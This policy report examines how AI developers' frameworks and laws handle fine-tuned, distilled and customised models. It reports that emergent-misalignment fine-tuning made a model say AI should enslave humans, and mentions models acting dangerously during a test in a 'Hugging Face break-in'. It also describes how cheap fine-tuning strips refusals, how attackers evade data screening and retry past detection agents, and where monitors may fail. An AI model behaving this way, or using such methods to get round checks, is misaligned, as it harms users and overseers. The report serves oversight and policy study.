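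Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and customers' fine-tuned versions of both, to shut down on 23 October 2026. o4-mini was the only model that customers could fine-tune with reinforcement learning on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals product, which its guides recommend for testing fine-tuned models, to close on 30 November. After that, customers who keep their models will have to test them with other tools.

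Microsoft still offers fine-tuning. In May 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini and four open-weight models, including the smaller gpt-oss model. Microsoft had already announced that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and said that hundreds of customers used fine-tuned versions of them.

Google's customers reported that they could not fine-tune its newest models. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a forum post from the first half of 2026, a customer wanted a successor to their tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google was about to retire that model. In *Allowlist request*, another customer asked for special access to tune a small Gemini 3.1 model after finding only 2.5 models on the list of tunable models.

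Customers of these services have mostly been tuning models a generation or more behind the newest. The important exception is GPT-5, which Microsoft lists for reinforcement fine-tuning in a private preview. OpenAI treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology, so customers in that preview may be retraining a model that needs strong safeguards.

The open-weight models that customers can fine-tune have become much larger. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that Tinker began with 14 text-only models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters.

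### The "enabling finetuning" example

The "enabling finetuning" example in version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers launching a fine-tuning service but not the models customers then make with it. A launch prompts a new review only if the change is significant and makes the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

Suppose Heron's developer reviews the model in August and opens fine-tuning in September. By December, customers have made 3,000 versions, and nothing in this example would prompt a review of any of them. It is also unclear whether the developer would need a new review if it later added reinforcement fine-tuning to a service that started with only supervised fine-tuning.

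The framework's scope rule could also cover individual customers' models, because it applies to new deployments and a customer's version running on OpenAI's machines is arguably one. A footnote exempts most derived models, but it refers to those that "we" distill, fine-tune or quantize. A customer's version only partly fits that description, because OpenAI does the training but the customer decides its content. OpenAI has not said whether the exemption covers these versions.

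A safety review done when a fine-tuning service opens could be quite precise, because the service limits what an attacker can do. On OpenAI's platform, a reinforcement fine-tuning job could use at most 50,000 training examples and had to use a supported kind of grader. Testers could train a copy of the model on dangerous tasks within the same limits and measure how well it performed them. This would follow from OpenAI's principle that testing should match the access it expects people to have.

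OpenAI had an early chance to apply the example with o4-mini, which it released on 16 April 2025, the day after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's guide includes a log of a real reinforcement fine-tuning job from 8 May. In its guides for customers, the company describes how it screens data and finished models, but does not mention reviewing the service under the framework. It may have done so without publishing the review, since it promises to report only on "major deployments".

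The gpt-oss experiments partly fill the gap. Because o4-mini scored about as well as gpt-oss after the same biology training, customers were unlikely to have pushed it over the High threshold for biology. But OpenAI published this result three months after customers could start training o4-mini, and it did not report a comparable one for cybersecurity.

### Harmless training and lost refusals

The best-known study of how fine-tuning affects refusals is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. They also tuned models on Alpaca, a widely used, harmless collection of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave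 harmful answers to about 32% of their test requests, up from about 5%. For the open-weight model Llama 2 7B Chat, the rate rose from under 1% to about 16%.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, probably partly because the data contains almost none. Nearly every example trains the model to do what the user asked, and this changes the same weights that produce the refusals the developer trained in earlier.

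Stanford HAI, a university research institute, argued in a policy brief on such experiments that closed models which customers can fine-tune are much closer in risk to open ones. This is right about refusals, which fine-tuning can cheaply remove from both kinds of model. But the brief overlooks some of the control a provider keeps. OpenAI can block a tuned model or close an account, and neither is possible with a downloaded copy.

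Later work suggests that part of the damage is avoidable. Kim and colleagues tuned Llama models on harmless data and reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing better training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025). A provider could build such settings into its service. But Microsoft lets customers set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, and Tinker customers write the whole training procedure.

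Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that safety scores varied surprisingly when they made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A single automatic check may therefore pass one version of a model and fail a nearly identical one. A provider could test each model several times, or set a stricter pass mark to allow for the variation.

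None of this changes a model's capability rating if the developer tested a version without refusals, but losing refusals weakens the safeguards. For a model rated below High, the result is mostly ordinary harmful content, which the 13 categories are meant to catch. For a model rated High, refusals may be one of the main protections against severe harm, and a customer can weaken them without intending to.

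### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

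The researchers fine-tuned other copies to find the cause. A copy trained on secure code stayed normal. So did a copy trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not explain the change. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant secretly working against its user.

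The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests, unlike a copy the researchers had tuned to comply with them. A check that only counts refusals could therefore miss this kind of damage. The researchers had tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, and no check on the data or the finished model stopped them at the time.

The effect varies a good deal between models and data sets. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in GPT-4o mini, and a weaker one in GPT-4o when they used fewer distinct examples. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced a stronger effect by fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters.

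The damage seems fairly easy to repair. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour. They also found a pattern in the model's internal activity, associated with toxic characters in its training text, that could predict whether a model would be misaligned. A provider with access to the weights could check every customer's model for such a pattern, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts could not.

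All of these data sets contained something harmful, even if it was narrow. Few drug companies will upload thousands of examples of deliberately bad advice, but an honest customer is more likely to upload harmful data by accident. For example, records from a help desk that routinely misled its callers might have some of the same effect.

### Gains in ability

Customers pay for fine-tuning because it improves a model at their task, sometimes by a lot. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used software tools correctly 42.9% of the time before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% after a newer method. A gain of either size would raise Heron's score from 50 to well past the cutoff of 60.

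That comparison exaggerates the risk for strong models, which may have less room to improve, as gpt-oss did in hacking. The customer also has to train on the dangerous skill or something close to it. Training on a house style for laboratory records would probably not improve Heron's troubleshooting.

OpenAI warns customers that reinforcement fine-tuning also can't help a model that never succeeds at a task, because there is no success to strengthen. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 500 attempts, and the service samples eight answers to each of 1,000 such problems. About 16 problems will produce at least one success that training can reinforce. If the model never solves them, all 8,000 answers fail and it learns nothing. Customers can therefore use this method to make a rare skill reliable, but they need demonstrations or other data to teach a skill the model lacks.

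Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things outside the customer's task. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, lightly fine-tuned commercial models and found that they improved on the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated (Lorica, 2026, *What I learned from companies training their own models*). A tuned model may therefore score lower than its parent on dangerous tasks, which gives some reassurance to a provider that doesn't retest it.

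Thomson Reuters then took a much more ambitious step. It continued the pre-training of a strong open-weight model on the company's own data and put it through several stages of post-training. Lorica names Cursor, C3 AI, ByteDance, Cisco and Reddit among the companies exploring similar work. This resembles METR's example of the biology start-up. More customers may do the same as hosted services close or stay limited to older models. The developer of the original model then has no part in the training or the checks.

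### Monitoring instead of testing

Providers can reply that they don't need to test every customer's model because they monitor its use. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, it said it ran automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitored their use. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats monitoring as a separate safeguard for cases where "a model does not refuse and provides assistance to harmful tasks". Separate models check requests and answers, block unsafe ones and pass others to human investigators, and OpenAI can ban the user.

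The monitor is a good defence against misuse because it is a separate system, so its weights don't change when a customer trains away Heron's refusals. OpenAI also requires "one or more" of its safeguards to cover each plausible route to severe harm, so strong monitoring could in principle make up for lost refusals.

However, the evidence that the monitoring works has to apply to the fine-tuned model. OpenAI suggests measuring how many harmful requests a monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. If it took those measurements on the original model's conversations, they may not hold for a version that a customer has trained to answer very differently. A review when the service launches could test this by running the monitor on deliberately altered copies of the model.

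Monitoring is less effective against harm that no user intended. For example, a customer's help-desk model might give careless medical advice in response to ordinary questions. A monitor designed to find people seeking weapons or exploits would be unlikely to flag those conversations. Only tests of the model's behaviour, or complaints, would reveal the problem.

OpenAI and Microsoft test the behaviour of customer-tuned models before release, but neither company describes testing them for dangerous capabilities, so the criticism that each one is a new model nobody has evaluated is fair only on that point. Even there, the criticism is weak if a fine-tuned test version of the base model stayed far below the High threshold. It is much stronger if the developer never trained a test version or if that version came close to the threshold.

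### Checking thousands of private models

Experts can't realistically test every customer's model. At two days each, 10,000 models would take one person about 90 years of work. Even a modest expert review would cost many times as much as training a simple small model, which Together AI put at $17 in *How to train your own Jev for $17*. Many customers would also object to outsiders examining models that contain their private data, whoever is legally responsible for the result.

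Researchers have found that attackers can evade automatic screening of training data, so some have proposed checking the finished model as well. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that inspects the training data, compares the model before and after training, and gives each fine-tuning job a risk score. With its best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It caught some attacks that had passed both data moderation and ordinary safety evaluations. Slight, accidental losses of safety from harmless fine-tuning remained hard to detect.

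Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 customer-tuned models, ten of them made by attackers. At those rates, the agent would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 others. Human reviewers would have to examine about 106 models instead of 10,000, and roughly one in 19 would be malicious. That workload is manageable, but four or five malicious models would go undetected. Attackers could also try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made three would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the agent, so the provider would need to close an account after the first confirmed case.

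Random sampling would instead estimate how often ordinary tuning does serious damage. If a provider thoroughly tested 300 randomly chosen models and found no serious loss of safety behaviour, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its models had such a loss. But the sample would have only about a one in four chance of including any of the ten attackers' models.

Providers could reserve capability tests for the jobs most likely to need them. They already know which model the customer started from, how much data the customer uploaded and, on services that receive the whole data set, what the data is about. If a customer fine-tunes a model just below the High threshold on a large set of virology or software-exploit data, the provider should run OpenAI's automated biology or cybersecurity evaluations before anyone uses the result. A job with fifty customer-service examples doesn't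 need these tests.

Idle models need less attention. Microsoft removes a tuned model from service after 15 days without use but keeps it in storage, and the customer can restore it at any time. A provider could rerun its checks when the customer restores the model, using any tests that have become available since it was trained.

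## How other developers' frameworks treat modified models

OpenAI's competitors also release updated, smaller and specialised models, and many of them have published safety frameworks. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler judged OpenAI's 2023 promise to fine-tune versions of its models for safety testing the strongest approach in the industry. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in 2026, and neither added such a promise. The three companies differ mainly in how they decide when an updated model needs new tests.

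### Whether testers must fine-tune

Anthropic's nearest equivalent was in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, a month after OpenAI revised its framework. Anthropic assumed that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so it promised to test models without their safety training. At a minimum, testers would do "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates". They would "also consider" how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, expert prompting and fine-tuning.

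Anthropic's testers therefore had to fine-tune any model that went through a full assessment, but only in general skills. They were asked to consider training a copy on a dangerous task, but didn't have to do it. This minimum was still higher than OpenAI's, which calls for a version that hardly ever refuses but not for training in tool use. The difference could affect test results, since part of the gpt-oss team's gain in biology may have come from training the model to use its browser.

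Anthropic also left what it called headroom in its assessments, in case someone modified a model through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or in the months after testing stole a model the company meant to keep private and trained it past a threshold. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

Heron scored 50 against a cutoff of 60, so under this rule an expected gain of 12 points from fine-tuning would have required its developer to treat the model as dangerous. But Anthropic set no figure for the headroom and admitted that estimating these effects was very difficult. A developer who guessed a gain of five points could have followed the same rule and concluded that Heron was safe.

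Anthropic's original 2023 policy was more specific. According to the change log in the current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation, presumably 1% of the model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, which cost roughly $4.2 million to train, that comes to about $42,000, while the attacker OpenAI's researchers imagined had a seven-figure budget. A 1% rule would match that attacker only for models that cost $100 million or more to train. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the percentage with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of adversaries. The new requirement is probably better for smaller models, but it is harder to check.

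Anthropic has since removed the 2025 passage on fine-tuning from its policy. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that a model is dangerous, for example through capability evaluations, and to share what it finds. This version does not mention fine-tuning. Anthropic's testers may well still fine-tune models, but the policy no longer requires them to.

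Google DeepMind is similarly unspecific. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, the company says it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with a model. The other augmentations could include fine-tuning, but Google DeepMind mentions it only as a way to make models safer. The company also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them. That is a good reason to train a copy of the model on the dangerous task, but Google DeepMind concludes only that its evaluations must be conservative.

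In May 2025 Anthropic's framework was stronger than OpenAI's on testing fine-tuned models, because it required some fine-tuning of models whose weights would stay private. Anthropic has since withdrawn that passage. OpenAI's text has not changed, and its bracketed example about released weights again makes it the most explicit of the three companies' main frameworks on such tests.

### Anthropic's old triggers

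Until 2026, Anthropic had the most precise published rule for when to repeat its tests. It did a quick preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model counted as notably more capable if either of two conditions held.

One condition was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which Anthropic measured by the model's performance rather than by the computing power it had used. The company looked at how much better the model did on automated tests in risky subjects, and worked out how much more training compute the older model would have needed to improve that much.

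Suppose that on one such test, each doubling of training compute has typically added five points. A gain of g points then equals a rise in effective compute by a factor of 2^(g/5), so a gain of ten points is a fourfold rise. In the earlier example, Heron went from 50 to 62 in four updates of three points each. After the third update, it has gained nine points, a factor of about 3.5. After the fourth, it has gained twelve, a factor of about 5.3, and the developer has to run the full tests. No single update comes close to a factor of four, but the gains add up because the developer compares each version with the last one it fully tested.

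The rule had a gap just below the trigger, so the third update would have reached 59, one point under Heron's cutoff, without a full test. Anthropic partly covered this by informally forecasting, at each full assessment, how much further training and better elicitation might improve the model before the next assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

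Effective compute was also a better measure of pre-training than of fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training and called measuring it an open research question. So it added a second condition, which applied when "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure the improvements themselves.

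The six-month condition also applied to existing models, so Anthropic might have to retest a model even if its weights had not changed. Retesting lets a developer account for tools that outsiders have built around the model since its last tests.

However, the jump in hacking scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took only three months. A similar jump could have fallen entirely between two of Anthropic's six-monthly assessments, and the effective-compute condition might have missed it if most of the gain came after pre-training. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment at any time, but that depended on someone noticing the jump.

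Anthropic had not set a threshold for cyber operations. Version 2.2 listed them as a capability that needed investigation, with specialised testing before or after deployment. Heron Code, the version with extra training in programming, could therefore have reached customers before anyone ran those tests.

If a model met neither condition and the officer did not step in, "no further testing is necessary". This resembles OpenAI's footnote exempting most derived models, except that Anthropic had to run some automated tests before exempting a model.

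### A missed deadline

Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one round three days late. The company said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation.

More importantly, Anthropic admitted that some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required between a model and the next danger level. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. It then dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work.

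A three-day delay is trivial, but employees and outsiders could hold the company to the deadline only because it was a number. OpenAI's promise to fine-tune versions for testing included no number that Adler could check.

### What replaced the triggers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of safety goals, Risk Reports and governance, but no longer has the section on capability assessment, which contained both triggers. In the change log, Anthropic calls the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate explanation, without mentioning that the triggers were removed.

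Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models as a whole. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. This partly preserves the old six-month schedule and includes derived models that the old rule would have exempted. If Anthropic sold Heron Mini and Heron Code, the next report would have to cover both, however small their gains.

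Anthropic might not analyze modified models separately. It writes that it "will likely analyze similar models collectively rather than individually", with a justification for each grouping. A model released the day after a report's coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months, because that report can take up to 30 days to come out and the next can take up to six months more. Anthropic publishes a system card when it launches a new model, which fills part of that gap.

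Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does not define the phrase and has not replaced the fourfold figure. Because the comparison covers all those models, a specialised version of a weaker model may never qualify. Heron Bio could be less capable overall than the developer's flagship but better at virology, and the policy doesn't specify whether overall capability or capability in a particular field counts.

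The separate analyses cover biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They don't cover hacking, which Anthropic addresses in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, introduced to meet a Californian law and other regulatory requirements. The company describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary view of best practice. The obligations relevant to a coding model with stronger hacking skills are therefore more likely to be in the compliance document.

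Anthropic has shown how a trigger can work without a numerical threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that one, and in February 2026 it published one for the next version, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Naming a specific model as the baseline makes the promise easier to check than referring only to significant gains, though people can still disagree about what "clearly" means.

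### Google DeepMind's test for a modified model

Google DeepMind has the most developed rule for updates among the current frameworks. It runs a full critical capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it decides whether it has made a "substantial modification". It requires another full assessment if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

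The second condition covers the case of Heron Bio. OpenAI's scope rule and footnote conflict on that case because a gain of only four points took the model past the cutoff. Google DeepMind gives reaching a threshold that the previous version had not reached as an example of a material increase, so the four-point gain would count.

Google DeepMind still has to notice the four points. After each round of post-training, it compares various copies of the model with the last one that had a full assessment, looking at the model's origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores. It "may also" run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. For Heron Bio, general benchmarks might show almost no change, while the optional light biology test would probably reveal the problem. A reviewer could also spot it when checking the model's origin, by asking what the extra training data contained.

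Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A fine-tuned version clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a distilled model does, because its developer may have trained it separately on a larger model's answers. A distilled model also may not count as a frontier model, which must have general abilities close to or above those of Google's other models. For non-frontier models, the company says only that it "may" check whether a full assessment is needed. A small distilled model with unusual skill in one dangerous subject could therefore go without a full assessment.

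In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the framework's new structure and thought it made clearer when and how Google reassesses new versions of a model. The post's main criticisms were that the framework still relies on internal judgement, and that its section on governance doesn't explain who decides what or who can block a release. Both affect the rule on modifications, because someone inside Google has to decide whether an improvement undermines the earlier safety argument, and the public has no way of knowing who that is.

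### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others

Other developers' frameworks vary more widely. METR compared twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The table shows which of the nine other companies set a schedule for evaluations, set conditions for halting a release, and said they intended to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

| Company | Drawing out full ability | Schedule for evaluations | Conditions for halting a release |
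|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the first column means that the company intends not to underestimate its models, but it doesn't show whether the company trains copies on dangerous tasks. METR credited Anthropic with both elicitation and a schedule, but it was assessing version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic rewrote two months later.

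xAI's framework has the most worrying gaps for modified models. It relies heavily on scores on set benchmarks, which METR describes as unusual among these policies. If testers don't try to draw out a model's full ability, a fine-tuned version may score much higher than the one they tested. A benchmark also doesn't help with an updated model if the developer hasn't committed to running it again.

Microsoft's scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rates a model as low if it doesn't respond to questions about such attacks or gives only information that is already public. Taken literally, this definition could give a low rating to a model that knows a great deal but refuses to answer. The rating would become invalid once a customer's fine-tuning weakened the refusals. Microsoft promises to draw out a model's full abilities, so its testers may remove refusals before they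 apply the scale, but the definition doesn't account for this problem.

Meta's highest risk level applies if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the attacks Meta has identified as potentially catastrophic. This test particularly affects open-weight models, since a new model doesn't meet it if one that anyone can download already provides the same help. The gpt-oss researchers warned against relying on such comparisons alone. Meta's other two levels, moderate and high, are based on how much a model helps an attacker, which makes them less prone to this problem.

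G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, says it must develop new measures for biological design tools, which are models built for biology. NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on a model's intended use and how independently it acts. Under a scheme like NVIDIA's, Heron Bio would get a different risk profile from Heron because of its intended use, even if the two had identical scores. It is sensible to look more closely at a model because of its specialised purpose, but not to look less closely at a general one, since users can do things that the developer didn't intend.

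### The three main frameworks side by side

The next table compares the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks with OpenAI's version 2. "Not addressed" means the framework's text has no provision on the subject, whatever the company does in practice.

| Question | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must testers train copies on dangerous tasks? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Given as an example, for models whose weights will be released |
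| Does it consider attackers who alter a model? | Yes, in recommendations for the whole industry | Yes, as a reason to protect the weights | Yes, depending on the access it expects them to have |
| What prompts new tests or analysis of an update? | A model "significantly more capable" than all those already analysed, or the next Risk Report | A gain that could undermine the earlier case for safety | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold |
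| Distilled models | Not addressed | Not addressed by name | Ordinarily no extra measures if the parent is below High |
| Fine-tuning services | Not addressed | Not addressed | Opening one can prompt a new evaluation |
| Models for internal use | Covered if they pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research | Covered for high-risk uses | Covered if they greatly extend what AI agents can do |

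The most important difference for modified models is which version each company compares an update with. In the example of Heron's four small updates, Google DeepMind would compare the last update, which scored 62, with the version that had the full assessment, which scored 50, and find a gain of 12 points. OpenAI's footnote can be read as comparing each update with the version before it, so the developer might find only four gains of three points.

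Anthropic's current rule falls between them, because Anthropic compares a new model with all those it has analysed in public, including in system cards. If the three intermediate versions had no published analysis, the comparison is with 50, but if each had a short one, it is with 59 and the last update looks small. A series of brief system cards could therefore make the rule less likely to trigger a separate analysis, although each version would at least have had some scrutiny.

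The other important difference is timing. Only Anthropic reports on a fixed schedule, so its Risk Reports must eventually address a model that has not changed but that outsiders have learned to use better. Google DeepMind may run its early-warning tests more often if progress suggests that its safety margin is too thin, and it reviews the framework itself at least once a year. OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations as elicitation improves, but sets no interval for retesting a model. Even with a fixed schedule, if Anthropic relied on old test results in a new Risk Report, it would meet the deadline without learning whether outsiders could now do more harm with the model.

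### Internal models

A developer may use a fine-tuned model internally for months without releasing it. All three companies' frameworks cover some of these models, mainly where the model itself could cause harm by acting badly or speeding up AI research.

Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if it could pose significantly greater risks of that kind than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this applies to any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model goes well beyond those it has already discussed, though staff may have been using the model for some time before that decision. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a review process before internal deployment and a note on how the report covers unreleased models. The chapter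 on misalignment has a separate section for models other than Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", which suggests that the main argument is mostly about those two.

Google DeepMind requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research, once a model reaches a relevant threshold. It doesn't require them for internal use of models that could help with weapons or hacking, because it reasons that background checks and access limits already deal with misuse by its own staff.

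That reasoning is plausible for ordinary staff use but weaker for a fine-tuned test version, which testers have deliberately made as dangerous as they can. In the Hugging Face break-in, the danger came from the models' own actions during a test, without a malicious employee. Google DeepMind's category of high-risk internal use includes any use with the potential for severe harm, so it might cover a similar test, but its examples don't include hacking evaluations.

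### Customised models for governments

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a provision for models customised for a government. Such a model can combine several changes that this report treats separately. Suppose an intelligence agency asks Heron's developer for a version that knows the agency's procedures, refuses fewer questions about weapons, and runs on the agency's own network. The developer would have to fine-tune the model, weaken a safeguard and give up some of its ability to monitor use.

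For models that needed ASL-3, its third level of protection, Anthropic's 2025 policy had two requirements that would have applied to part of this. Before sharing a version with reduced safeguards with trusted users, Anthropic had to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". It suggested vetting users, securing access, monitoring, keeping logs and planning for incidents. If a model ran in a partner's environment, Anthropic also had to document how it would meet the same standard there. These are reasonable conditions for an agency's model, though monitoring and logging would be hard if the agency kept its conversations secret from the developer.

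Neither requirement appears in that form in the current version. Anthropic still plans "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The current version mentions governments mainly as places where misaligned AI systems may one day be able to do serious damage.

Anthropic's reporting rules also don't require it to cover such a model. Its Risk Reports must include models it has deployed publicly and certain models it uses internally. A version of Heron that only one agency can use is neither, nor is a private model that a customer makes through a fine-tuning service. Anthropic may include other models voluntarily, but says that doing so creates no further commitments.

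Google DeepMind's framework has an exception that might cover a government agency's version of a model. The company may skip the full assessment for a "low-risk external deployment" if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. It defines such a deployment as a small, private release to particular groups or organisations, and gives the example of a release to a small number of trusted testers. An agency is a particular organisation, and probably a well-vetted one, but it may use a model for much longer and for more consequential work than a tester would. Whether the exception applies depends on how the internal body interprets "low-risk".

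### Firm and hedged commitments

Anthropic's firmest current promises are about reporting. It "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" and will commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could easily check whether it met these deadlines. Anthropic also promises to analyse any individual model that "we determine" is significantly more capable, so it decides when that promise applies. It separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

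Google DeepMind's main rule is to conduct a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, apart from the low-risk exception, and to check later versions for material changes. Its wording is less firm in the parts that matter most for derived models. The company "may" run light dangerous-capability tests on an update, "may" check models that are not at the frontier, and follows the whole process "as appropriate". It will involve outsiders "where appropriate" or "as needed".

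Among the frameworks in METR's comparison, Meta's has the firmest wording. It says "we will stop development" of a model that reaches the critical threshold if Meta cannot make it safe. The least firm is xAI's, which describes procedures that the company "may utilize". Amazon's falls in between, because it says development teams "will apply appropriate safeguards" to a model that crosses a threshold but lets Amazon decide what is appropriate.

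OpenAI's rule that elicitation "should be tailored" to expected access is about as firm as Google DeepMind's "seek to apply" and less firm than Anthropic's 2025 minimum, which uses "will". OpenAI's 2023 promise, "we will be running them", was both firm and specific to the dangerous task. No current text from the three companies is both.

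## What the law requires when a model is modified

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their main safety frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them when they like. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have added duties that a company cannot drop on its own. Each set of rules has to specify when a modified model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it.

### California's SB 53

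California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

Suppose Heron's developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 1 × 10²⁵ for post-training. Heron's total of 9 × 10²⁵ is below the threshold, so it is not a frontier model. The developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Heron Code in programming, which brings that version to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and makes it a frontier model. If later training did not count, a developer could avoid the threshold by ending the original run just below it and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

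A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers basic information such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates was above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish this information in a system card.

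SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" or set a threshold based on computing power or gains in test scores. Instead, each large developer must set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a report, and describe them in its published framework. Google DeepMind's rule on "substantial modification" would be a reasonable one to copy, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

Whether a modified model counts as a minor variant can depend on what the developer tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber refused far fewer cybersecurity requests than its parent but scored only slightly higher on writing exploits. A developer that looks only at capability could call such a model a minor variant, even though the change in its safeguards is obviously substantial.

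SB 53 is harder to apply to distilled models. Heron Mini may have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations in its own training, and the law doesn't make clear whether the computing power used to train the larger model counts towards the total. It is also unclear whether a separately trained small model is a "version" of the large one. Quantization rounds a model's weights without further training, so a 4-bit copy of a frontier model remains over the threshold, but the developer decides whether the rounding is a substantial change.

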